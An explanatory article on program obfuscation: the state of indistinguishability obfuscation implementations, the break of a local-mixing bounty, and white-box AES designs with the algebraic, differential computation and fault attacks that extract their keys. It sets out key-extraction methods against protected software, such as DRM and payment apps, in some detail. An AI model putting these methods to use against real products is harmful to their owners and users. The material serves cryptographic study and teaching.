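The basic method protects only programs whose outputs look random. To obfuscate an ordinary program C, the designer obfuscates C(x) ⊕ Hash(x), and the user computes Hash(x) and removes it. The security argument treats the hash function as an idealised random one and assumes LWE, private-coin evasive LWE and a new assumption called all-product LWE. All-product LWE is roughly the assumption that the encodings for all 2^L inputs look random together, even though their secrets are products of the same few matrices. Suegami tried to derive it from ordinary LWE but succeeded for only part of the data. The paper argues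 that the new assumption avoids a known attack on related schemes, but few people have had time to look for other attacks.

The June 2026 revision of the paper estimates that the new step takes at least 2^118 (about 3 × 10^35) times less computation than the old transformation from functional encryption to iO. The step now accounts for less than 10^−31 percent of the estimated time needed to run an obfuscated program. Practically all the remaining time goes into decrypting the underlying functional encryption, which the new method still requires, so the total running time falls by a factor much smaller than 2^118. In his July essay, Buterin calls the remaining running time "planetary" rather than galactic, and still infeasible.

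### What people have actually run

The existing programs are small, and none of them implements a complete obfuscator for general circuits.

| Implementation | What it obfuscated | Cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apon and colleagues, 2014 | A check for one secret 16-bit value, with 15 AND gates | 6.5 hours to obfuscate; 31 GB; 11 minutes per input | Security parameter of only 52; multilinear map that attackers later broke |
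| Halevi and colleagues, 2017 | A pattern matcher with 100 states and an 80-bit input | 23 days and 400 GB of memory to obfuscate; 9 TB; under 25 minutes per input | Secure only for programs that read each input symbol once |
| Suegami, 2025 code for Diamond iO | A function with a hard-coded key | Full scheme still infeasible in July 2026 | Several parts missing or simplified |

The times for the 2014 program come from the detailed measurements of Apon and colleagues. The conclusion of their paper gives about 9 hours and 3.3 hours instead, apparently from before they adopted a faster way to run the program.

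A 16-bit function has 65,536 inputs, so its full truth table would fit into 8 kilobytes. That table would satisfy the definition of iO perfectly, so the 31 GB file demonstrates the method but has no practical advantage. Salted hashing also hides a password using far fewer resources.

Apon and colleagues published a 14-bit version as a public challenge. Bernstein, Hülsing, Lange and Niederhagen found the hidden value in about 17.5 minutes on 22 machines. They made the program run faster, reused intermediate results and tried all 16,384 inputs, without breaking the multilinear map.

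The 2017 program takes an 80-bit input, which has about 10^24 possible values, too many for a lookup table to be a practical alternative. It can check, for example, whether a text contains any of 100 secret strings. Halevi and colleagues made the obfuscation feasible by leaving out the protection against mixed inputs, so it works only for programs that read every input symbol once. Including the protection would have made the scheme's parameters at least several hundred times larger. Lewi and colleagues had earlier obfuscated an 80-bit password check, which needs far fewer states. Halevi and colleagues did not expect any implementation of the schemes available in 2017 to go much further.

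The Diamond iO code inserts the input as the theory requires, but Suegami lists several omissions elsewhere. The code can perform only linear operations homomorphically, and its first pseudorandom function turned out to have no security proof. It encrypts a fixed key instead of a whole circuit and leaves out the hashing step that extends the method to ordinary programs. Suegami adds that the parameters may be too optimistic. The benchmarks therefore measure the speed of only some parts, and a secure version of the whole scheme would need more computing resources.

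### Moving part of the problem into hardware

*HardCODE* (Saha, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) makes iO efficient by dropping the requirement that everything run in software. It assumes that the user has a simple tamper-proof module with a secret key inside. With this module, the design provably achieves iO for all circuits of practical size, provided that one-way functions exist and that certain networks of substitutions and permutations, the usual building blocks of ciphers, behave as cryptographers expect.

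They tested it with a commercial type of security module and the network from PRESENT, a small standard cipher, and report very little overhead. They call the result the first practical demonstration of iO. The test circuit, C-17, has only six gates and five input bits, so its complete truth table has 32 rows.

The test shows that a hardware-based version can run, but it doesn't bring software-only iO any closer. An attacker who extracts the key from the module defeats the protection, so the safety of the user's secret depends on the chip, as it does with a trusted execution environment. Someone willing to trust a chip could more simply run the whole program inside one.

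### The $10,000 bounty

In another approach, local mixing, the obfuscator writes a program as a long sequence of simple operations, then repeatedly replaces short stretches with different operations that have the same effect. Researchers hope that after enough replacements, nobody can recover the original structure. Local mixing uses neither lattices nor pairings.

In November 2024 the Ethereum Foundation and two partners, Phantom.zone and 0xPARC, offered $10,000 to anyone who could undo an early implementation. They generated a random program with 1,024 operations on 64 bits and expanded it to more than 200,000 operations. To win, a contestant had to produce an equivalent program with at most 1,024.

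Killari (2025), in *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty*, describes how the winner used a standard compiler technique called peephole optimisation. All the operations were reversible, and many undid themselves if repeated. If such an operation appeared twice and nothing in between touched the bits involved, both copies could be removed.

Killari first built a table of all programs with up to three operations on four bits, which took up more than a gigabyte. The attack program then went through the obfuscated code and replaced each short group of lines that involved at most four bits with the shortest equivalent in the table. This alone removed more than half of the operations. Killari then had the program randomly swap neighbouring lines that did not affect each other, which brought new combinations together. For groups with five to eight bits, the program looked for bits that made no difference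 to the result and eliminated them until the group was small enough for the table.

The result had 1,023 operations, and Killari later reduced it to fewer than 800. The organisers checked it against the original on random inputs and accepted it. They acknowledged that a bug in their obfuscator had made the task easier, and local mixing's inventors argue that a correct implementation should resist such attacks. The break is therefore stronger evidence against that implementation than against the idea. But the attacker was new to the subject and did not need to understand what the program computed, which is a poor sign for any design whose security depends on code being hard to simplify.

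By August 2026 the designers had added several steps before the mixing. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (Buterin, 2026) explains that the obfuscator first turns the program into a reversible circuit. An AND gate maps three of its four inputs to the same output, so a long random sequence of such gates tends to destroy information, whereas a reversible gate loses none. But someone could run a reversible circuit backwards, or put a 1 on a helper wire that is supposed to start at 0 and learn about the program from the result. A hardening step adds extra wires to prevent both. A later step, called gadgetization, compensates for information that mixing alone would leave exposed.

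No proof connects the security of this design to a well-studied mathematical problem. Buterin compares the design to hash functions, which cryptographers came to trust after decades of attacks and improvements, and reports that its designers hope to use AI to shorten that process to a few years. He calls the approach "a wild and risky bet" and notes that many similar attempts at white-box cryptography have failed. The comparison with hash functions is only partly reassuring, because a hash function has no secret structure to hide and its designers can choose any function, while an obfuscator has to preserve the exact behaviour of someone else's program.

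### Forecasts of practical iO

Barak wrote in 2016 that obfuscators might take "years, if not decades" to reach large-scale use. *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (2025), by Suegami and Bottazzi, who are among the most optimistic researchers, proposes obfuscating one general-purpose circuit once and using it for every application. Other software would compute on encrypted data, and the obfuscated circuit would only check a proof of correctness and release the result. Suegami and Bottazzi still need practical ways to prove that an encrypted computation was correct, to check such proofs inside the obfuscated circuit, and to evaluate a pseudorandom function there. They describe these tasks as technically concrete, provided that their lattice assumptions remain secure.

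PSE's *Machina iO*, an Ethereum research project that develops Diamond iO, set a roadmap target of obfuscating and running a program with at least 64 input bits by the third quarter of 2026. It called this the "first practical iO beyond lookup-table scale". An undated version of the roadmap puts overall completion at 10% and lists the first task, homomorphic multiplication, as in progress. On 21 August, halfway through the target quarter, Buterin wrote that Diamond iO was still not efficient enough to run.

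Buterin's June essay compares iO today with SNARKs in 2010, when these short proofs that a computation was done correctly were also impractical. SNARKs later became fast enough for everyday use on blockchains. He imagines researchers and AI systems removing one bottleneck after another until an obfuscated program takes a day to run on a powerful graphics processor. That would be fast enough for a secret-ballot election, which needs only one count, but not for a video player, which has to decrypt many frames a second.

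## White-box AES and the algebra that broke it

Companies needed to hide keys in software long before anyone could build iO. In 2002, Chow, Eisen and colleagues at Cloakware, a software-protection company in Ottawa, published a practical attempt in *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation*. They turned the standard cipher AES into a network of disguised lookup tables. Two years later, cryptographers working at France Télécom showed how to extract the key in about a billion steps. Other designers repaired the scheme several times, and attackers broke the repairs too.

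### Keys on other people's devices

When a subscriber plays a film, the player has to decrypt it on the subscriber's own computer. An ordinary AES program keeps its key in memory, where the subscriber can see it with a debugger and malware can find it by searching for data that looks more random than its surroundings. Payment apps later had the same problem, because a phone that imitates a payment card in software may store its transaction credentials encrypted, and the app needs a key to decrypt them.

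Chow and colleagues promised fairly little. They mainly wanted to prevent "global cracks", in which someone publishes a key or code that defeats the protection for everyone. A subscriber who keeps decrypting films on one computer does the seller limited harm. They compared their method to smart cards, which many companies still find worth using even though attackers regularly break them. They conjectured that no perfect long-term defence exists, and recommended replacing the software regularly so that each version has to resist attack for only a limited time.

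Their method produces slow, bulky programs with a fixed key, so it does not suit email encryption, where keys change often. It works better for a key that only decrypts other keys, because this step takes up very little of a player's computing time.

### The parts of AES

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time. The version with a 128-bit key has ten rounds and expands the key into eleven round keys of 16 bytes each. A normal round has four operations:

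- It combines each byte with a byte of the round key by exclusive-or.
- It replaces each byte using a fixed table of 256 entries, called the S-box.
- It rearranges the 16 bytes.
- It mixes them in groups of four. From the bytes a, b, c and d, for example, it computes 2·a ⊕ 3·b ⊕ c ⊕ d, where the multiplication follows special rules that always give another byte.

The last round leaves out the mixing and adds the eleventh round key at the end.

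The S-box and the mixing coefficients are public, and only the round keys are secret. Anyone who learns one complete round key can run the key expansion backwards to get the original key.

The S-box is also the only part of AES that isn't affine. A function L is linear if L(x ⊕ y) = L(x) ⊕ L(y) for all x and y, and an affine function is a linear one followed by exclusive-or with a constant. Affine functions are easy to recover from examples because each example gives a set of linear equations.

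### Turning the cipher into tables

A single table of all the cipher's inputs and outputs would hide the key perfectly, but it would take up about 5.4 × 10^39 bytes. Chow and colleagues tried to approximate it with thousands of small tables.

They began by merging the key into the S-box. For a key byte k, the program stores the table

T(x) = S(x ⊕ k),

where S is the S-box. This takes 160 tables, one for each byte in each round. The key no longer appears in memory as such, but the tables don't hide it yet. Anyone can look up T(0), which equals S(k), and find k in the public S-box.

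Next, the designers split up the mixing step. Each group of four output bytes is the exclusive-or of four contributions, and each contribution depends on only one input byte. A table with 256 entries of four bytes can therefore store the value of one contribution for every possible input byte. They merged these tables with the key tables, so a single lookup adds the key, applies the S-box and computes one of the four contributions.

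The program also uses tables to add up the four contributions. An exclusive-or table for two whole bytes would take 65,536 bytes, so the designers split each byte into two 4-bit halves. A table that combines a half from each of two bytes takes only 128 bytes. Rearranging the bytes requires no table, because the program passes each byte to a different place.

### Encodings that cancel

The tables now perform AES, but anyone can read the key from them. To hide it, Chow and colleagues disguised each table with random encodings, which are one-to-one relabellings of its inputs and outputs. If a table T feeds its output into a table R, they replace the two with

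T′ = g ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹ and R′ = h ∘ R ∘ g⁻¹,

where f, g and h are random encodings and ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. T′ applies the encoding g to its output, and R′ removes it before doing its own work. The encoding never appears separately in the program.

A toy cipher with 2-bit values shows the effect. Its first table uses the key 2 and its second uses the key 1. To keep the example small, only the value between the two tables is encoded.

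| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public S-box S | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| First table, T(x) = S(x ⊕ 2) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Second table, R(x) = S(x ⊕ 1) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Secret encoding g | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Published T′ = g ∘ T | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Published R′ = R ∘ g⁻¹ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

For the input 0, the original tables give T(0) = 2 and then R(2) = 1. The published tables give T′(0) = 0 and then R′(0) = 1. The final answer is the same, but the value in between has changed from 2 to 0.

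An attacker who studies only T′ learns nothing about the first key, because each of the four possible keys would produce this table under exactly one encoding. Cryptographers call this property local security. Muir (2013), in *A Tutorial on White-box AES*, explains that the full-size key tables have it too. Changing the key byte only relabels the table's inputs, and a different input encoding could have the same effect.

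The protection weakens when the attacker looks at more than one table. Composing T′ with R′ removes g and gives 1, 3, 2, 0. Only four of the 16 possible pairs of keys produce that sequence.

### Why 4-bit encodings were not enough

Because the exclusive-or tables work on 4-bit values, the encodings have to as well. There are 16! (about 2 × 10^13) such encodings, but each one renames values without changing how often they occur. In the first row of the AES S-box, for example, two values occur four times each in the first four bits of the entries, and another occurs twice. Chow and colleagues showed that an attacker could use these frequencies to match the encoded rows with the original ones and work out the output encodings.

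They therefore added "mixing bijections", random invertible linear functions that spread each bit over a larger block. In every round after the first, one acts on the 8-bit input of each key table. Another acts on the 32-bit result of each mixing step. Removing the 32-bit bijections requires an extra set of tables, which roughly doubles the number of tables in most rounds.

The finished program has 770,048 bytes of tables and makes 3,104 lookups to encrypt one block. The standard table-based version that Chow and colleagues used for comparison needs 4,352 bytes and about 300 operations.

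### External encodings change the cipher

All the encodings described so far cancel inside the program, so they do nothing to prevent code lifting. To make a copied program less useful, Chow and colleagues also encoded the input and output of the whole cipher. If D is AES decryption with the hidden key, the program computes

D′ = G ∘ D ∘ F⁻¹,

where F and G are random encodings of 16-byte blocks. A film service would apply F to each encrypted block before sending it, and another part of the player would remove G, perhaps just before showing the picture. Someone who copied only D′ could not use it on ordinary AES ciphertexts, and its output would still be scrambled.

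External encodings also protect the first and last rounds. Without them, the attacker knows the real input to the first tables. Chow and colleagues estimated that an attacker could recover a whole round key from such a weakened version after about 2^13 (8,192) single-round encryptions.

The drawback is that D′ is no longer AES. A film company that controls both the server and the player can add F at one end and remove G at the other, but a bank's server or another company's software built for standard AES cannot process the encoded data correctly. Derbez, Fouque and colleagues say in *On Recovering Affine Encodings in White-Box Implementations* that such a program is not properly an implementation of the cipher inside it. Alpirez Bock and colleagues think the modified cipher has limited practical use when remote systems handle both encodings. If the player has to remove G itself, a white-box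 attacker can look for the code that does so.

### The 2004 attack

Chow and colleagues measured security mainly by counting how many combinations of encodings and secret functions could have produced a given table. The exclusive-or tables were the weakest, with about 2^48 possibilities each. Trying them all would have taken about three days on a 1 GHz computer, but nobody knew how to recognise the right one.

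Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation*, avoided this search by composing the tables instead of studying them one at a time. They presented the attack at a 2004 conference. When an attacker runs all the tables for one group of four bytes in a round, the encodings between those tables cancel. Only the encodings at the edges remain, and the first output byte is

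y₀ = Q₀(2·S(P₀(x₀) ⊕ k₀) ⊕ 3·S(P₁(x₁) ⊕ k₁) ⊕ S(P₂(x₂) ⊕ k₂) ⊕ S(P₃(x₃) ⊕ k₃)).

Here x₀ to x₃ are the encoded input bytes, the functions P remove their encodings, k₀ to k₃ are bytes of the round key, and Q₀ encodes the result. The other three output bytes have the same form with the coefficients in a different order. The attacker can choose the inputs and see the outputs, but doesn't know the functions P and Q or the key bytes.

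**Reducing the encodings to affine functions.** The attacker fixes x₁, x₂ and x₃ and tries all 256 values of x₀. The resulting table has the form

f_c(x₀) = Q₀(u(x₀) ⊕ c),

where u is an unknown function and c is an unknown constant that depends on the fixed bytes. Changing x₃ gives a second table with a different constant, d. Running the first table backwards and then the second forwards cancels u:

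f_d(f_c⁻¹(y)) = Q₀(Q₀⁻¹(y) ⊕ β), where β = c ⊕ d.

This new table removes the encoding, adds β by exclusive-or, and puts the encoding back. By trying every value of x₃, the attacker gets 256 such tables, one for each possible β, but doesn't know which β each table uses.

Composing two of these tables combines their constants by exclusive-or. The attacker can therefore choose eight tables that generate all the others, label them 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, and calculate labels for the rest. These labels match the true constants up to an unknown linear function. The attacker then looks up the entry for 0 in each table and lists the results by label. This list is Q₀ with an unknown affine change to its input.

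The attacker needs at most 2^24 steps, or about 17 million, to remove the non-linear part of each output encoding. Each output encoding cancels with an input encoding in the next round, so this simplifies those input encodings as well.

**Solving for the affine functions.** There are still about 2^70 possible affine encodings for a byte, far too many to try, so the attacker compares two output bytes, y₀ and y₁. When only x₀ varies, both depend on the same hidden S-box output, which the cipher multiplies by 2 in y₀ and by 1 in y₁. An affine function therefore relates y₀ and y₁, and the attacker can find it with linear algebra. Varying only x₁ gives another affine function, with the coefficients 3 and 2.

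The attacker combines the linear part of the first function with the inverse of the second, which removes the unknown encoding of y₁ and leaves A₀ΛA₀⁻¹. Here A₀ is the linear part of y₀'s encoding, and Λ is multiplication by a number calculated from the four public coefficients. The attacker then solves for A₀ up to multiplication by one unknown byte.

The attacker uses the S-box to identify that byte, trying all 65,536 combinations of the byte and one unknown constant. For each guess, the attacker removes the supposed encoding and applies the S-box in reverse. The result is affine only for the correct guess, which gives P₀(x₀) ⊕ k₀. The S-box's non-linearity, which is essential to the security of AES, helps the attacker recognise the correct guess.

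The attacker now has P₀ combined with the key byte k₀ and needs to separate them. Repeating the same steps on the previous round reveals that round's output encodings, and P₀ must be the inverse of one of them. Once the attacker knows P₀, they can compute k₀ directly.

An implementation may also shuffle the order of the bytes, so the attacker recovers the keys of two consecutive rounds. The AES key expansion fixes the relation between these keys, so the attacker can put the bytes in the right order and then calculate the original key.

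Attacking one round, which has 16 encodings, takes about 2^28 steps. The whole attack covers three rounds and takes 3 × 2^28 steps, or about 800 million. This takes only a few minutes on a PC, according to *Cryptanalysis of the Xiao–Lai White-Box AES Implementation* (De Mulder, Roelse and Preneel, 2013).

### Making the attack faster

In 2012 Tolhuizen reduced the cost of the first stage to less than 2^19 steps, which left the 65,536 guesses in the second stage as the slowest part. Lepoint, Rivain and colleagues (2014), in *Two Attacks on a White-Box AES Implementation*, then found a quicker way to reject wrong guesses. Every affine function satisfies

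f(a ⊕ b) = f(0) ⊕ f(a) ⊕ f(b),

so the attacker can check this for one pair of inputs before testing the whole function. A wrong guess nearly always fails. The average test takes fewer than five evaluations instead of 256, and the whole attack takes about 2^22 steps, or four million. At that point, the non-linear encodings add almost nothing to the cost of the attack.

Lepoint and colleagues also describe a separate attack that takes about 2^22 steps. It works because an encoding that hides two values still reveals whether they are equal. The attacker sets three of the four input bytes to zero and varies the fourth, then does the same with a different byte. Whenever an input from each series produces the same encoded output, the unencoded outputs are also equal, which gives a linear equation in the hidden S-box outputs. With 1,020 such equations in 510 unknowns, the attacker can express everything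 in terms of a single unknown and finish with a short search. Chow and colleagues had noticed in 2002 that encoding preserves equality, and had used this to attack a weakened version of their own design.

### Repairs and further breaks

Chow, Eisen and colleagues at Cloakware also published a design for DES, the standard that AES replaced, in *A White-Box DES Implementation for DRM Applications*. They intended it for digital rights management, which controls what users can do with the films, music and books they receive. Jacob, Boneh and Felten broke it the same year by changing intermediate values and studying the faulty outputs. A 2005 redesign resisted their attack but was broken two years later.

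| Design | Main change | Who broke it, and when | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's AES, 2002 | Original design | Billet and colleagues, 2004 | 2^30, later 2^22 |
| Redesigned DES, 2005 | Resists the 2002 fault attack | Two research groups, 2007 | 2^14 in one attack |
| Bringer, Chabanne and Dottax's AES | Adds disturbances to hide the algebra | De Mulder, Wyseur and Preneel, 2010 | 2^17 |
| Xiao and Lai's AES, 2009 | Encodes at least two bytes together | De Mulder and colleagues, 2012 | 2^32 |
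| Karroumi's AES, 2010 | Rewrites AES in equivalent forms | Lepoint and colleagues, 2013 | 2^22 |
| Baek, Cheon and Hong's AES, 2016 | Disguises two AES rounds in parallel | Derbez and colleagues, 2018 | 2^31 |

Xiao and Lai responded to the 2004 attack by making the encodings wider. Their key tables take two bytes at once, so each occupies 256 kilobytes. But they used only linear encodings, which always turn zero into zero. A table therefore outputs zero only when both of its S-boxes do, and an S-box outputs zero only when its input is hexadecimal 52. An attacker who finds the table input that gives zero gets an encoded version of the two key bytes. De Mulder and colleagues then recovered the encoding with an existing algorithm for comparing linearly disguised functions, which they sped up using other information the design leaks.

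Karroumi instead changed the arithmetic. There are many equivalent ways to represent the bytes that AES multiplies, and each gives a different-looking version of the cipher. Karroumi chose one at random for each group of four bytes and estimated that the 2004 attack would then take 2^93 steps. Lepoint and colleagues showed that the change added no security. Switching between representations is a linear relabelling of bytes, and the original design already applied random relabellings of that kind. The new tables therefore had the same form as the old ones, and the old attacks still worked.

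Baek, Cheon and Hong estimated that breaking their scheme would take 2^110 steps. Derbez and colleagues wrote a program that recovered its key and external encodings in about 12 seconds on a desktop computer.

They also gave a general algorithm that makes further repairs of this type look unpromising. It recovers any affine encodings wrapped around a layer of known S-boxes, however the designer chose them. For AES, it takes about 2^32 steps, whereas directly applying an earlier general method would take about 2^149. If a design also has non-linear encodings, the attacker must remove them first, as in the 2004 attack. The main part of the algorithm comes from work Biryukov and Shamir published in 2001, a year before the first white-box design. Derbez and colleagues report that many people in the industry were still unaware that this work applied to white-box designs.

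### Whether AES can hide its key at all

These attacks work because the encodings cover small blocks and cancel in predictable places, and because the functions between them are public apart from the key. Other ciphers with these features have the same problem. *Cryptanalysis of White-Box Implementations* (Michiels, Gorissen and Hollmann, 2008) identified a whole class of block ciphers that the 2002 techniques fail to protect. Later designers tried white-box versions of ciphers that use addition, rotation and exclusive-or instead of S-boxes, but *Cryptanalysis of ARX-based White-box Implementations* (Biryukov, Lambin and Udovenko, 2023) presented attacks on those.

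None of this follows from the 2001 impossibility theorem, because its proof does not apply to AES. Muir complains that people sometimes wrongly cite the theorem as proof that white-box ciphers cannot work. Billet and colleagues saw practical evidence that building a strong white-box cipher is "not an easy task", but no evidence that it is impossible.

According to Alpirez Bock and colleagues, researchers had broken every published white-box version of a standard cipher by 2019, at least in theory. Nobody has shown that an AES program of usable size can keep its key from a white-box attacker. If such a program exists, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) could in principle hide the key equally well, but iO is still too slow to use.

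Companies still sell white-box AES and usually keep their designs secret. This makes the algebraic attacks harder to apply, because the attacker needs to know which part of the cipher each table computes and what kind of encodings the tables use. Finding this out from a commercial program can take a skilled analyst a long time, especially if the vendor has also scrambled the surrounding code.

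## Extracting keys without understanding the code

Vendors who hide their white-box designs violate Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Hiding the details still worked fairly well for years. In 2007 Wyseur published a compiled DES program with a built-in key and challenged others to extract the key, which nobody did until 2012.

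In 2016 Bos, Hubain, Michiels and Teuwen published differential computation analysis (DCA), an attack that requires almost no knowledge of how a program works inside. Alpirez Bock and colleagues, who extended this work in 2019, report that DCA recovered the key from Wyseur's program in less than an hour, including the time to download the program.

### Recording the program as it runs

DCA adapts power analysis, in which an attacker finds a chip's key by comparing many measurements of the chip's power use with predictions based on guesses of the key. An attacker who has the software doesn't need to measure power, because they can read the exact value of every bit as the program runs.

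The attacker runs the program under a tool such as Valgrind or Pin, which programmers use to find memory errors. The tool inserts instructions that log every memory address the program reads or writes, together with the data. A plot of one run often shows which cipher the program contains. Ten similar blocks in the plot suggest AES with a 128-bit key, and sixteen suggest DES.

The attacker then runs the program many times with different known plaintexts and keeps one kind of data, such as the bytes the program writes to its working memory. Each run produces a long row of bits. The rows line up, so the 5,000th bit in every row comes from the same point in the computation. To get equally exact data from a chip, an attacker would have to cut it open and touch each line of its memory bus with a needle.

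### Testing a guess

AES begins by combining each plaintext byte p with a key byte k and looking up S(p ⊕ k) in its public S-box. The attacker doesn't know k but can try all 256 possible values. For each guess, the attacker calculates one bit of S(p ⊕ k) for every run and sorts the runs into two groups by whether this predicted bit is 0 or 1. If the guess is right, the program processed different bits in the two groups, so their recordings should differ somewhere. If it is wrong, the groups are practically random and should look alike on average.

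Suppose the hidden key byte is 16. The table shows eight runs, with predictions for the lowest bit of the real AES S-box's output. The last row contains invented recordings from one position in the program, where an encoding has changed two of the eight bits.

| Plaintext byte | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted bit if the key byte is 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
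| Predicted bit if the key byte is 17 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recorded bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the guess 16, the attacker predicts a 1 for plaintext bytes 2, 3, 5 and 6. The recorded bits in those runs are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.75. The bits in the other four runs average 0.25, so the difference is 0.5. With the guess 17, both groups average 0.5, so the difference is 0. The attacker repeats this for every guess and every position, and picks the guess that produces the largest difference at any position.

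Eight runs would be too few in practice, because some wrong guesses would score well by chance at one of the thousands of positions. But the attacker can test each key byte separately, so recovering a whole AES-128 key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128.

### Which programs fell

Alpirez Bock and colleagues report results for five programs.

| Program | Cipher | Recordings needed |
|---|---|---|
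| Wyseur's challenge, 2007 | DES | 65 |
| Hack.lu conference challenge, 2009 | AES | 16 |
| SSTIC conference challenge, 2012 | DES | 16 |
| Karroumi's design, programmed by Klinec, 2013 | AES | 2,000, later about 500 |
| NoSuchCon conference challenge, 2013 | AES | Resisted |

The two programs broken with 16 recordings had no internal encodings. For Karroumi's design, the attackers recovered 15 of the 16 key bytes from 2,000 recordings and could find the last one by trying every possible value. They then predicted a value from partway through the S-box calculation instead, and recovered all 16 bytes with about 500 recordings. A laptop made these recordings in about 200 seconds and analysed them in less than 30.

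The NoSuchCon program resisted DCA because unknown external encodings scrambled both its input and its output. DCA requires either the real plaintexts or the real ciphertexts, and the attackers had neither. But an algebraic attack later recovered the key, after several people had laboriously removed the program's obfuscation.

All five were public challenges or academic code. Commercial products usually surround the cipher with further obfuscation and checks for debuggers, but Alpirez Bock and colleagues say that recording tools handle such measures very well. Seker, Eisenbarth and Liśkiewicz likewise write in *A White-Box Masking Scheme Resisting Computational and Algebraic Attacks* (2021) that DCA defeats many obfuscation methods. Keeping the design secret therefore gives little protection if an attacker can run the program repeatedly and knows its inputs or outputs.

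### Why random encodings leak

A table hides its key if a random encoding covers its whole 8-bit output, but designs like Chow's encode each 4-bit half separately.

The lowest bit of a 4-bit half is 0 in eight of its 16 possible values and 1 in the other eight. The encoding relabels the values, and any given bit of the new labels is 1 for exactly eight of the 16. If four of those eight come from each group, the averages are equal and this bit leaks nothing. A random encoding splits them evenly only about 38% of the time. In the example above, the split could be two and six, which gives averages of 2/8 and 6/8, a difference of 0.5.

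For the correct key byte, the difference over all inputs must therefore be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The attacker can also try every combination of a predicted bit and a recorded bit, and they are very unlikely to all give a difference of 0. Alpirez Bock and colleagues tested 10,000 tables with random 4-bit encodings. The largest difference for the correct key byte was at least 0.5 in all but 34 tables, and DCA identified that byte in all but three.

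Chow's mixing bijections can stop the basic attack, because the exclusive-or of several bits agrees with any one of them only half the time. The attacker can then predict exclusive-ors of S-box output bits instead of single bits. There are 255 possible combinations, but 34 are enough to recover a key byte with 99% probability in a design like Chow's, so the attack becomes only about four times slower. Tang, Gong and colleagues report that Lee and co-workers later disputed part of this explanation, tracing the leak to imbalance in the encodings rather than to how many bits each output combines.

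In simulations, the share of random encodings that let DCA find an AES key byte fell from 97% for 4-bit encodings to 37% for 6-bit and 0.2% for 8-bit ones. But in *Analysis and Improvement of Differential Computation Attacks against Internally-Encoded White-Box Implementations*, Rivain and Wang (2019) showed that DCA can still break 8-bit encodings if the attacker predicts a value from later in the cipher.

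They chose a byte from the output of the first mixing step. It depends on four plaintext bytes, so they kept two of those fixed and guessed the two key bytes for the other two, which gave 65,536 possibilities. The target now depended on 16 varying input bits, but the encoding still covered only eight. Many inputs therefore led to the same encoded value, and the statistical leak returned. They recovered the two key bytes from 1,800 recordings of an AES program with 8-bit encodings, which people had believed resistant to DCA. They needed 4,000 recordings for another program, which Lee and colleagues had designed specifically to resist DCA.

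Rivain and Wang also found a much faster method, which works because encodings preserve equality. For each guess, the attacker predicts which pairs of runs produce the same hidden byte and looks for a position where exactly those pairs match. Sixty recordings were enough to recover the two key bytes from either program. They contain 1,770 pairs, of which about seven should match by chance.

Even wider encodings would help little. With 16-bit encodings, this method would still need only a few hundred recordings, but a single table for the exclusive-or of two encoded values would take more than 8 gigabytes.

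### Changing a value and comparing the outputs

In DCA, a white-box attacker only observes the program. The attacker can also change a value during a run and compare the faulty output with the correct one, as Jacob, Boneh and Felten did with the first white-box DES. This is called differential fault analysis.

In AES, a good place to make the change is just before the last mixing step, in the ninth round. Changing one byte there alters four bytes of the ciphertext in a recognisable pattern. The attacker can therefore flip bits at random and keep only the outputs that show this pattern, without first finding the right place in the code.

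Let δ be the exclusive-or of the original byte and the changed one. If it was the first byte in its group, the mixing step turns this difference into four differences,

2·δ, δ, δ and 3·δ.

The only secret in the last round is its key. The attacker guesses the four key bytes that affect the altered ciphertext bytes and uses them to undo the last round for both outputs. If the guess is right, the four differences have this form for some value of δ. Wrong guesses rarely produce this form, so a few different faults are enough to identify the four bytes. After doing the same for the other three groups of key bytes, the attacker has the whole round key and can calculate the original AES key from it.

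Alpirez Bock and colleagues needed 40 faults to extract the key from Wyseur's DES, 60 for the SSTIC program, 80 for Karroumi's design and 90 for the Hack.lu program. Internal encodings gave no protection, because changing one encoded byte still changes exactly one byte of the hidden state. The NoSuchCon program resisted again, since its unknown output encoding hid the effects of the faults.

On a chip, an attacker has to cause faults with a laser or by disturbing the clock or power supply, and a modern smart card may destroy itself if it detects this. In software, flipping a bit takes one line in a debugging script. Chips often protect themselves by doing the calculation twice and comparing the results, but a white-box attacker can copy the faulty result over the correct one before the comparison. Alpirez Bock and colleagues suggest that designers could instead carry error-correcting data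 through the calculation, or choose encodings that spread each fault over more of the cipher, but they leave the strength of both methods to further research.

### Masking without a source of randomness

Chip designers protect against power analysis by masking. The chip picks a random bit r and stores two shares, r and x ⊕ r, in place of a secret bit x. Each share alone is random, so neither correlates with x. A designer can also split x into more shares, so that an attacker must combine all of them to learn anything about x.

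This defence is weaker in software because the attacker controls the source of randomness. Bos and Michiels point out that an adversary can disable that source. If r is then 0 in every run, the second share always equals x, and if r is always 1, it is always the opposite of x. In either case, DCA finds a difference of 1 for the correct guess.

The designer therefore has to calculate the masks from the plaintext, the only input that must change from run to run, and hide this calculation in the program. An attacker who finds the calculation can remove it. Noise in measurements of a chip also makes it harder to combine several shares, whereas a software attacker sees every share exactly.

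Even if the masks stay hidden, the attacker can combine recorded bits. With two shares, the exclusive-or of the right two positions gives x, so higher-order DCA tries every pair. With three shares and 1,000 positions, there are about 166 million combinations, and the number rises steeply with each further share.

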